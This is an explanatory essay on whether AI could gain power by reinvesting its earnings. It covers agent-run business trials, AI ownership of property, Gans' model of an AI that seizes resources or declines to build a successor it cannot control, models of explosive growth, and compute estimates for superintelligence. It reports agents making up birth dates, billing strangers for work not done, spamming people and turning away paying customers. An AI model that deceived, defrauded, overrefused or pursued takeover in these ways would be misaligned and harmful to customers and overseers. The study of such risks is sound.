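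The most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on 30 November 2026. Three of the newest models each started five real businesses. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, and they had 24 hours to deliver something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money.

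| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $0.09 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. The losses exclude the cost of running the models, which was by far the largest expense in Bottleneck Labs' test.

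Claude's result is more encouraging for the loop than the ranking suggests. Its products included reports on energy rules, sold to builders, and printed funeral programmes. Of the people who clicked on its adverts, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Claude had reached 4% with the same spending, it would have had revenue of about $1,640 against costs of $1,710, almost breaking even before paying for compute. Three days is also a very short time to judge a new company, and many human founders would have lost money too.

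Andon Labs has run two longer experiments, and neither has done well. In April, Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described a San Francisco boutique where an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. By September, the news site SFGate had visited and published a report, which Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summed up as no customers and fast losses.

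In Stockholm, an AI agent called Mona runs a café. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering, for a kitchen with no stove. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. In terms of the worked example, Mona costs at least $2 an hour and earns less than $2, before rent and wages.

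These tests are small, and most come from two companies whose business is running such experiments. As of December 2026, no agent in any of the tests has earned enough from the public to pay for its own compute and have money left to expand.

### Whose money would it be?

All of these agents were spending someone else's money. Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market", but an AI can't own a shop because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's staff are legally employees of Andon Labs. When Luna decided in August to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

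An AI that wanted to keep its earnings would need a legal owner for them, or would have to pretend to be one. The agents in Andon Labs' latest test ran into this problem almost at once, even though the company had supplied their bank accounts. When websites asked for a date of birth, Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused because that would be "a false statement about identity". GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't even accept a website's terms of service on behalf of its business. An AI therefore needs human help to get further unless it is willing to lie, and lying that gets it past a sign-up form is less likely to work on a bank that checks identity documents.

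Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent hardware for an AI, and points out that customers of cloud companies generally don't need to appear in person. This would solve the legal problem, but the ally would legally own everything, and the AI couldn't go to court if the ally kept the money.

Detection is a serious obstacle for an AI that cheats. In Bottleneck Labs' test, Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it. It then billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 sent so much spam to job seekers that one of them complained in a public thread. An AI that did honest work and paid its bills would attract less attention, at least while it was small. A larger business has to deal with tax authorities, auditors and banks, and it's difficult to buy a data centre's worth of chips without anyone asking who the customer is.

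The AI would also depend on its suppliers. Baristas make Mona's sandwiches, and people build and repair the machines it runs on. An agent based on a commercial model depends most on the model's developer, which it has to pay for every token. If such an agent found a very profitable line of work, the developer could raise its prices, cut the agent off or enter the same business itself.

A company could still run the loop on an AI's behalf, since it can own property, open bank accounts and sign contracts for chips. AI companies already do something like this when they sell their models' work and spend the proceeds on compute, along with a great deal of investors' money. This version of the loop is far more realistic than one in which an AI secretly earns a fortune.

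But when a company reinvests its profits, the company grows richer, not the AI. Its managers decide whether to spend the profits on compute or pay them out to shareholders, and they could replace the AI with a competitor's model. The AI gains more say over the money only if people leave more of these decisions to it, as Andon Labs deliberately does with Luna. An AI could then direct large amounts of money without owning any, though whether that much wealth would give anyone control over the world is a separate question.

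### Small errors over a long plan

An AI that runs a business reliably for an afternoon could still be very likely to fail over several years. Growing from a small shop to a large share of the economy would take many decisions in a row, and some mistakes are fatal to a business. A single run of Vending-Bench 2 involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If one message in 1,000 contained a fatal mistake, fewer than 1% of businesses would survive 5,000 messages. If the rate were one in 10,000, 61% would survive.

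Most mistakes aren't fatal, and good organisations catch them. Anthropic found that forcing its shopkeeper to follow procedures was one of the most useful changes it made, and compared this to the institutional memory that bureaucracy gives a human firm. But written rules help only if the agent remembers them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone had to remind Luna of an attendance policy it had written itself before it dismissed the employee who had been late.

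Extra copies of the same AI don't help much in catching errors. In Project Vend, Anthropic appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline on the AI shopkeeper. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic explained that both agents used the same underlying model and so had many of the same blind spots. In a firm with a million copies of one AI, the copies could all make the same bad decision at the same time.

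### Would an AI build a successor it couldn't control?

An AI that earned enough money could pay for a more powerful AI instead of more copies of itself. Gans argues that it might refuse because the new AI might take everything for itself, which is the same reason people worry about building a superintelligence.

Gans models a "jungle economy", which he takes from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In this economy, a stronger agent can seize whatever a weaker one owns instead of trading for it. Gans adds a single AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It starts with no strength but can spend resources to gain some. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than the AI spent on it, the AI keeps going until it is stronger than every human and owns everything.

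Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular goals, and that gaining strength requires an AI that specialises in gaining strength. The paperclip AI now has a control problem, as Gans defines it, because the new AI has different interests, wants more resources than the paperclip AI and everyone weaker hold together, and is stronger than the paperclip AI.

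The specialist would therefore take the paperclip AI's own resources and use them to become even stronger, and paperclip production would end. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. It would still switch on research AIs, because they have no strength and can't seize anything. Gans concludes that such an AI could gain resources only through voluntary trade.

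Gans discusses two objections. The first is that a superintelligence might be better than people at giving another AI the right goal, and could build a specialist that hands over whatever it seizes. Gans doubts this, because the specialist could never be sure its job was finished and might keep accumulating strength just in case. The second is that an AI might improve itself directly and keep its original goal, without creating a separate successor. Gans says his paper can't settle whether that is possible, and if it is, his conclusion fails.

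The model has two further limits that matter for the reinvestment loop. First, an exact copy of the paperclip AI has the same goal as the original, so their interests don't conflict, and nothing in the model discourages an AI from making a million copies. Second, the model includes only one AI. If several were competing, an AI that declined to build a stronger successor might lose to one that took the risk, a worry companies already have about their rivals.

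Gans claims that an AI that only trades can't make people worse off. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the reinvestment loop consists of voluntary trade. The claim holds for people who choose to trade with the AI, but others can still lose. If the AI sells accounting at a tenth of the usual price, accountants lose income, and if it outbids everyone for electricity, households pay more.

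Gans also mentions proposals to ban AIs from owning property, and suggests that such a system might largely enforce itself, because an AI could gain more from the protection of property rights than from violating them. This would hold only for an AI weak enough to need that protection.

### Could one firm end up owning everything?

Firms run by humans tend to become less efficient when they grow too large, because managers have too much to follow, good managers are hard to find, and head office loses touch with what its branches are doing. AI managers would change this, because a firm could copy its best one as often as it liked. If a firm can run its thousandth business as well as its first, it has no obvious reason to stop expanding. The firm whose money grows fastest could keep buying the next-best opportunity until it owned everything worth owning.

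Copying does remove one limit on the size of firms, but that isn't enough to produce a single owner. If every firm can use the same AI, they can all copy the same excellent manager, and none has an advantage. As in the example of the AI with a millionth of the world's capital, firms that earn equal returns keep the shares of capital they started with.

Luck would slowly make some firms larger than others. Suppose 1,000 equal firms all use the same AI, and each year a firm has an even chance of growing by 30% or shrinking by 10%. After 50 years, about three of them will have had at least 35 good years. A firm with exactly 35 is about 40 times as large as a typical one but owns less than 2% of the firms' combined assets. One firm could absorb the rest only if being larger raised its returns, for instance because only the largest firm could afford the next generation of chip factories.

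Copying also doesn't remove every disadvantage of size. A copy in a Stockholm café lacks what a copy in San Francisco has learned unless someone passes the information on, which takes compute. Competition authorities can block mergers, and the owner of a mine or a chip factory can refuse to sell.

New technology also often favours newcomers. Landowners held much of Europe's wealth before the Industrial Revolution, but industrialists who started with far less overtook them because most of the growth came from factories and railways rather than land.

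The argument becomes much more plausible if firms don't all have the same AI. A company that built a far better model could use it to run its own businesses instead of selling access to it. This would give the company the lasting advantage that the reinvestment loop needs, and it could spend its profits on building the next model before competitors caught up. The loop would then combine both routes to a godlike AI, self-improvement and resource acquisition, but it would last only as long as the company's lead.

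## Could reinvestment by AI make the whole economy explode?

A company can grow by taking customers, staff and machinery from its rivals, but the economy as a whole grows only by producing more. We can manufacture more machines but not more people, which has always kept growth slow.

Economists often describe the problem with a formula in which output, Y, depends on the number of machines, K, and workers, L:

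Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Doubling both workers and machines doubles output, but doubling only the machines raises it by just 26%, because each worker then has twice as many machines to run. The extra machines also wear out, and replacing them takes a growing share of output until nothing is left for expansion. After that, output grows only as fast as the workforce, unless technology improves.

AI and robots that could do any job would remove this limit, because factories could then produce workers too. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start with the extreme case in which machines can replace people completely:

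Y = A K + B L

Here B is what each person produces, and A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5 and all output goes into new machines, their number grows by 50% a year, not counting machines that wear out, and what people produce soon becomes a negligible share of output. Growth is exponential while A stays the same, and faster than exponential if the machines also do research that raises A. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would greatly speed up growth even if AI did no research, whereas automating research alone might not.

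The formula leaves out things that nobody can manufacture, such as land. Trammell and Korinek also consider a case where natural resources receive 5% of income. With a constant population, a fully automated economy would then grow 20 times as fast as its technology improves, compared with about 1.5 times today. If technology improved by 1% a year, the economy would grow by 20% a year instead of about 1.5%. That growth is exponential, so scarce natural resources prevent a singularity in this case, but the economy still grows much faster than it does today.

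### Software, chips and factories

AI could speed up its own growth by improving software, by improving and buying chips, and by building factories. Improving software is the fastest of these because it requires no physical construction, and each round of improvement takes weeks or months.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or more by doing a professional's work. At that profit, investors would invest heavily in making more chips, which would provide more AI workers and allow larger training runs that make each worker better. But new chip plants take years to build, and new chip-making technology can take even longer to develop.

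In the slowest loop, robots build factories that make more robots. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. Making more than that would require new factories, most of which take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

The slower loops may be more dependable. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. This is probably because software needs a constant supply of new ideas, which get harder to find, while a company can build a second chip plant much like the first. According to 80,000 Hours, people who stress software tend to expect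 an explosion within 3 to 12 months of AI automating its own research, while people who stress chips and robots expect one to take 5 to 20 years.

### How the loops combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. In the technological loop, research in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips speed up work on algorithms. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more chips.

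A stripped-down version shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every part of the economy, and the AI workforce grows by 1%:

- Research effort on software rises by f%. If the returns to research are 1.2, algorithms become 1.2f% more efficient.
- Research effort on chips also rises by f%. Returns have been about 5 there, so a dollar buys 5f% more compute.
- Output rises by f% once ordinary machinery has caught up, so the economy can spend f% more on chips.

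Together, these enlarge the AI workforce by another 7.2f%. If that is more than the original 1%, each round of growth is bigger than the last. Growth therefore becomes explosive when f exceeds 1/7.2, or about 14% of tasks.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the threshold at 13% using their full model, which also covers research in other industries. Chips matter most, and automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in ordinary production. The effects also get much stronger near the threshold, and automating 8% of tasks would already double the economy's long-run growth rate.

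In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and a singularity follows within six years. The simplified version shows why that 5% can matter. If the returns to software research were 0.8, a feedback loop through software alone would die out. But automating 5% of chip research adds 0.25 and automating 5% of production adds 0.05, which brings the total to 1.1 and makes growth explosive.

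The six-year estimate is much less certain than the mechanism. Davidson and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and "back-of-the-envelope", and add that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to diverge. AI would also have to do all the software research, including choosing which ideas to test. Most importantly, both the 13% and the six years depend on the assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work.

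### Tasks that hold output back

The history of automation is a good reason to doubt that assumption. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If plentiful machine work could easily make up for scarce human work, the owners of machines should have received a much larger share of income by the end. Their share rose only from 35% to 42%, because machines became so cheap at the tasks they took over. (The estimates of automation are rough. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks and judge when machines had taken over each one.)

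Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links", and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. To see what this implies, suppose people do every task in an economy, all tasks cost the same, and AI suddenly does some of them in unlimited amounts. Total output would rise by these factors:

| Share of tasks AI takes over | If the displaced workers stay idle | If they all move to the remaining tasks |
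|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

If AI did unlimited work at half of all tasks and the displaced workers did nothing else, this economy would become only about a third richer. Retraining those workers would matter more than any further improvement in the AI.

Over time, growth in the Jones and Tonetti model depends mainly on how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated. Their share has shrunk by about 1.7% a year since 1950, and each percentage point of that decline adds about 1.43 points to growth in income per person. Growth accelerates because new technology speeds up automation, which leads to more new technology. But if machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be on a steady trend.

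Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, there is no explosion at either speed, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, the paths to explosion and stagnation look the same for 75 years, so economic data may give little warning of which is coming.

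Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links are important, but show that fast enough automation can overcome them. In the Jones and Tonetti model, 30% growth would require tasks done by humans to disappear at about 21% a year, or 12 times as fast as they have since 1950. That rate looks absurd if engineers have to automate each job separately, but much less so if one machine can learn them all.

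Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts this. It forecasts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. In the fastest scenario in a later version of the Jones and Tonetti paper, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Jones expects jobs such as rewiring a renovated building, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, to remain hard to automate for decades. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these jobs that growth requires.

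The evidence for that date is weak. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer, and assumes the same pattern will hold for physical work. Still, a robot that could learn any job would break with the past century of automation, so we can't use the history that Jones and Tonetti measured to predict whether somebody will build one.

Binder (2026) replies differently in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arguing that heavy industry can expand even if AI never replaces babysitters and lawyers, because steelworks and robot factories depend very little on services like babysitting. Trammell and Korinek likewise show that machines could multiply quickly while the need for human labour still limited the supply of consumer goods.

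GDP might then grow far more slowly than industry, because the prices of robot-made goods would collapse. Physical quantities matter more to whether AI could become godlike, since the owner of a billion robots could use them all however little they added to GDP. Weak links may not offer much protection either. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging one link can cause large losses, so a powerful AI could do great harm well before it brought great wealth.

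### How fast could robots build robots?

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even without new technology. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole set of industries could reproduce itself.

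Robots add little to the cost. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The speed of growth therefore depends mostly on ordinary equipment and buildings. Construction and machinery now make up about 6% of the American economy, but they would make up more than a third of an economy growing as fast as possible.

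The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the same calculation, adds obstacles one at a time. These are the resulting doubling times in years:

| Obstacles included so far | Round-the-clock shifts, with normal stoppages | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and their computers | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 1.0 | 0.6 |
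| Waiting for construction and deliveries | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 | 1.2 |

No single obstacle comes close to stopping growth. Running out of oil would be the most serious shortage, but Binder expects it to come after the economy has grown severalfold. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity becomes the limiting industry in a solar-powered economy because its equipment takes 1.6 years to pay for itself.

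Explosive growth would also take several years to start, since the economy has few of the necessary robots and machine tools today. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that total output would take about five years to double if 13% of GDP went into the automated sector, and about twelve if only 0.1% did. Investing 130 times less adds only seven years because a sector that doubles every year can grow 128-fold in that time. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive during the early boom, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

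These estimates assume that AI and robots can already do every job in the supply chain. Nobody has built even a small set of factories that can reproduce itself without people, so there is no measured doubling time to compare with the estimates. The tables date from 2017 and describe an economy that grew by a few per cent a year. A shortage of a minor component that hardly matters at that pace could hold up the whole economy at 80% a year. Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could do it until production had grown 20-fold. That works only if they can learn the task and are willing to do it.

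Actual robot production is growing far more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. Makers of humanoid robots could currently produce at most about 500,000 a year, because they lack enough high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that make a robot's joints strong and accurate. That is 30 times what they make now, but exceeding it requires new factories. These figures are for robots that people build, so they don't measure how quickly robots could build one another.

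80,000 Hours points out that a fruit fly can copy its brain and body in about a week, so physics allows very fast reproduction. But flies eat food that other organisms have made, while robot factories would have to start from ore.

### From 20 terawatts to the whole Sun

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The sunlight striking Earth carries about 174,000 terawatts, 8,700 times as much, so human energy use would match it after about 13 doublings. Matching the Sun's entire output, about 19 trillion times our present use, would take about 44 doublings.

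| Doubling time | All the sunlight striking Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 10 years | 33 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
| 2.2 years | 29 years | 97 years |
| 3 years | 39 years | 132 years |
| 35 years (2% growth a year) | 455 years | 1,540 years |

Growth would transform the world well before the full 13 doublings. 80,000 Hours cites a Forethought calculation that 5% of the solar energy reaching Earth could run about 100 trillion robots if they were as efficient as the human body. Reaching that point would take roughly nine doublings, so a lack of energy is unlikely to stop an industrial explosion in its early years.

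The table assumes that each doubling time stays constant, which is very unlikely. Each doubling has to add as much capacity as already exists. The thirteenth would mean going from capturing half of Earth's sunlight to all of it, with panels over every ocean, farm and forest. The remaining 31 doublings would have to take place in space, and American factories in 2017 are almost no guide to how fast those could go.

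### Would markets favour machines that multiply?

An economy in which machines build machines could also stop producing things for people. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) show how competition between firms could lead to this even if no AI wanted power.

In the model, each firm owns one machine, which turns electricity into output. The machine's AI decides how much output goes into new machines and how much into goods for people. Ideally, each machine builds exactly one replacement and uses the rest of its output for people. But small programming errors cause some machines to put slightly more into new machines, which inherit the error.

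If buyers could see exactly how every AI worked, they would pay less for the faulty machines, firms would use fewer of them and the error would die out. But buyers would see only an imprecise measure of each machine's performance, so they might notice a large error but would find it hard to tell a small one from chance. As the error gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage in reproduction.

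Suppose an error makes a machine build 1% more new machines, and the lower price cancels only a tenth of that advantage. The machine's descendants then multiply 0.9% faster per generation than other machines, so after 1,000 generations their number relative to the others has grown almost 8,000-fold. Another small error can then spread in the same way. Ely and Szentes prove that, unless AI is perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

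The proof shows where the process would end but not how long it would take, and its model leaves out two defences. Firms can copy software exactly and compare each copy with the original, which living things can't do with their genes. A government could punish firms whose machines build too many other machines. Both defences would be weaker if AI systems trained their own successors, because nobody can yet reliably tell from a neural network's internal numbers how it will behave.

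Competition could limit human consumption even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equally large countries whose automated economies could each grow 80% a year. If one reinvests everything while the other reinvests only half and lets its people consume the rest, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

### How much of the loop exists in late 2026?

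Big technology companies are already investing huge sums in AI. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Excluding Oracle, the companies' spending plans for 2026 alone add up to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), compared with about $410 billion spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

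Earnings from AI are much smaller. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, and could not have paid for its growth out of that revenue. The loss doesn't show that running today's models is unprofitable, because part of the money went on developing future models.

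That revenue had almost tripled in a year, which is very fast for any company but slower than the four- to fivefold yearly growth that 80,000 Hours reported for frontier AI companies. Growth may have slowed further since. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

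The effect on the wider economy has been small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, partly because most of the money goes on imports. An economy growing by 30% a year would add that much in about four days. Furman's estimate covers the construction of data centres, not the work that AI does inside them, and he calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

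Most of the money for the next round of chips still comes from the technology companies' older businesses and from investors and lenders, rather than from AI's earnings, so the economic loop is not yet running by itself. The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

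## How much compute would a superintelligence need?

Estimates run from a single computer chip to more compute than the universe could supply. The largest assume an AI that reasons perfectly or simulates the world exactly. The smallest start from the human brain, which uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. If the small estimates are right, the biggest AI companies may already own enough chips and lack only the right software. If the large ones are right, a superintelligence could not be built until after an industrial explosion, if at all.

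### Where "near-infinite" comes from

One source of the idea is AIXI, the theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, present it as an answer to the question of how to build an AI with infinite computation. Before each action, AIXI would do the following:

1. Consider every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far.
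2. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simple explanations count for more.
3. Work out what each program predicts would follow from every possible course of action.
4. Take the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because some of these programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which ones (*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, 2020). Hutter's own account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the model's "major drawback". Leike and Hutter prove that no program can reliably find even a nearly optimal plan and then stop. The best they can offer is a procedure whose answers eventually settle on a good action, without any signal that they have settled.

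Hutter also described a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. A computer could run this version in principle, but there are more than 10^90 possible programs of 300 bits (about 38 characters of text), compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*. He said that the best possible agent would almost certainly simulate every universe it might be in, and would be hopelessly slow, but that for any fixed amount of compute, such as 10^40 operations, there is some best way to use it. The second idea is more useful for thinking about real machines, because their compute is always limited.

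The other source of the idea is the belief that a superintelligence must never be wrong. In *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, James La Forte, an IT professional and writer, argues that such an AI would produce correct answers without any experiments. He says this would require a perfect internal simulation of the world, and therefore infinite compute. But he does expect what he calls supercharged general intelligence, comparable to millions of the smartest people in a field working around the clock. Such a system could well count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so much of the disagreement is about what the word means.

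The human brain is a more sensible starting point than AIXI for estimating how much compute a superintelligence would need, because people solve problems without considering every possible program or simulating the world exactly. An engineer who designs a bridge ignores the individual atoms, uses approximations that are good enough, and tests the parts that look doubtful. An AI could beat the engineer by using better approximations and choosing better tests.

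### One brain and one chip

The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). How much computing it does with that power is much less certain. The most thorough attempt to find out is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- Model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does, and count the operations.
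- Take a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as part of the visual system, and scale up.
- Use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to calculate the most it could be doing.
- Use the amount of information that moves around the brain as a clue to how much it computes.

Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. A rough version of that method counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. The AI engineer Jacob Cannell estimates that there are perhaps 10^14 of these a second in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. If imitating each signal took ten operations, imitating the whole brain would take 10^15 operations a second.

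That is also Carlsmith's central estimate. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and sees less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He warns that the science is far from settled and that he isn't a neuroscientist.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, also does about 10^15 operations a second and draws 700 watts, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). One such chip therefore matches the central estimate for a brain but uses 35 times the power. The number of chips needed to match a brain varies greatly across Carlsmith's range.

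| Operations a second to match a brain | H100 chips per brain | Power | Brains that 100,000 chips could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 7 W | 10 million |
| 10^15 | 1 | 700 W | 100,000 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 70 kW | 1,000 |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 700 MW | 0.1 |

These figures cover only arithmetic. A brain-sized network also has to fit into a computer's memory, and Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* calculates that a single chip from 2021 has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 chips could hold one such network and run about 1,000 copies of it at once. That averages about one chip per copy, but running a single copy would be expensive because it would still need all the chips.

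Training an AI takes far more compute than running it, and the nearest human equivalent to training is growing up. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 30 years of experience takes about 10^24 operations. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed could perform that many in 28 hours.

Cannell estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took perhaps 10^25 operations to train, or about ten human lifetimes at 10^24 operations each. It still couldn't do most people's jobs, which suggests it lacked something other than raw compute. The lifetime figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain.

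### Thinking 10,000 times faster

Matching a brain isn't the same as surpassing it, and the simplest way to surpass it might be speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in the online companion to their 2025 book, on the page If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural signal. Then a machine could think faster than a person by a factor of:

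10^9 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

A year of human thought would take such a machine about 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 operations generous, but the figure covers only passing on a signal, not the work a neuron does in deciding whether to fire. They would be surprised if the decision took well over 1,000 steps in a row, though they acknowledge that scientists haven't agreed on a number. The argument also assumes that a machine only has to do the abstract work of thinking, not copy the chemistry of a neuron.

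The calculation shows how quickly the steps of a thought could follow one another, but not how much hardware that would take. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain running 10,000 times faster needs 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s. The chips would all have to exchange results a million times a second to keep up. Light travels only 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the machine would have to fit into one large building and lose almost no time passing signals between chips. This is physically possible, but much harder to engineer than running 10,000 separate minds.

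Cannell objects that today's chips are poor at running a brain-sized mind faster than a brain. Their transistors are fast, but fetching a huge network from memory piece by piece uses up that speed. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that a million chips would let someone run about a million brain-sized minds at ordinary speed, not a thousand minds at 1,000 times the speed. Chips that stored and processed data in the same place, as synapses do, would avoid much of this problem. Cannell estimates that such a brain-like machine would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed and 10 kilowatts at 1,000 times the speed. On that basis, 10,000 times the speed would take about 100 kilowatts, well within the reach of a small company.

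Speed could also reduce the total number of operations needed. Yudkowsky claims that a builder who can run a billion operations in a row each second, where a brain can run only about 100, could achieve general intelligence with fewer operations in all. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* gives the example of a programmer calculating the sine of an angle. With only two steps allowed, the programmer has to store an enormous table of answers, but with 200 steps, a short formula is enough. The brain is so slow that evolution could never have used a method of seeing that takes 1,000 steps in a row. Cannell answers that doing one thing at a time leaves most of a chip's circuits idle, and that successful AI systems run in parallel, like brains. He is right about the systems so far, but better methods may exist.

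Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a much lower guess: when AI takes over AI research, AI researchers would work about 50 times as fast as people. This figure is the product of 3 for never resting, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for using quicker models on easy steps, rounded down. The two estimates are compatible because 50 is a forecast for the first such systems, while 10,000 is a claim about what hardware could eventually do.

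### What physics allows per watt

If a machine needs much more compute than a brain, the next limit is energy. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information always releases some heat. The least heat that a computer can release by erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, is:

E = kT ln 2

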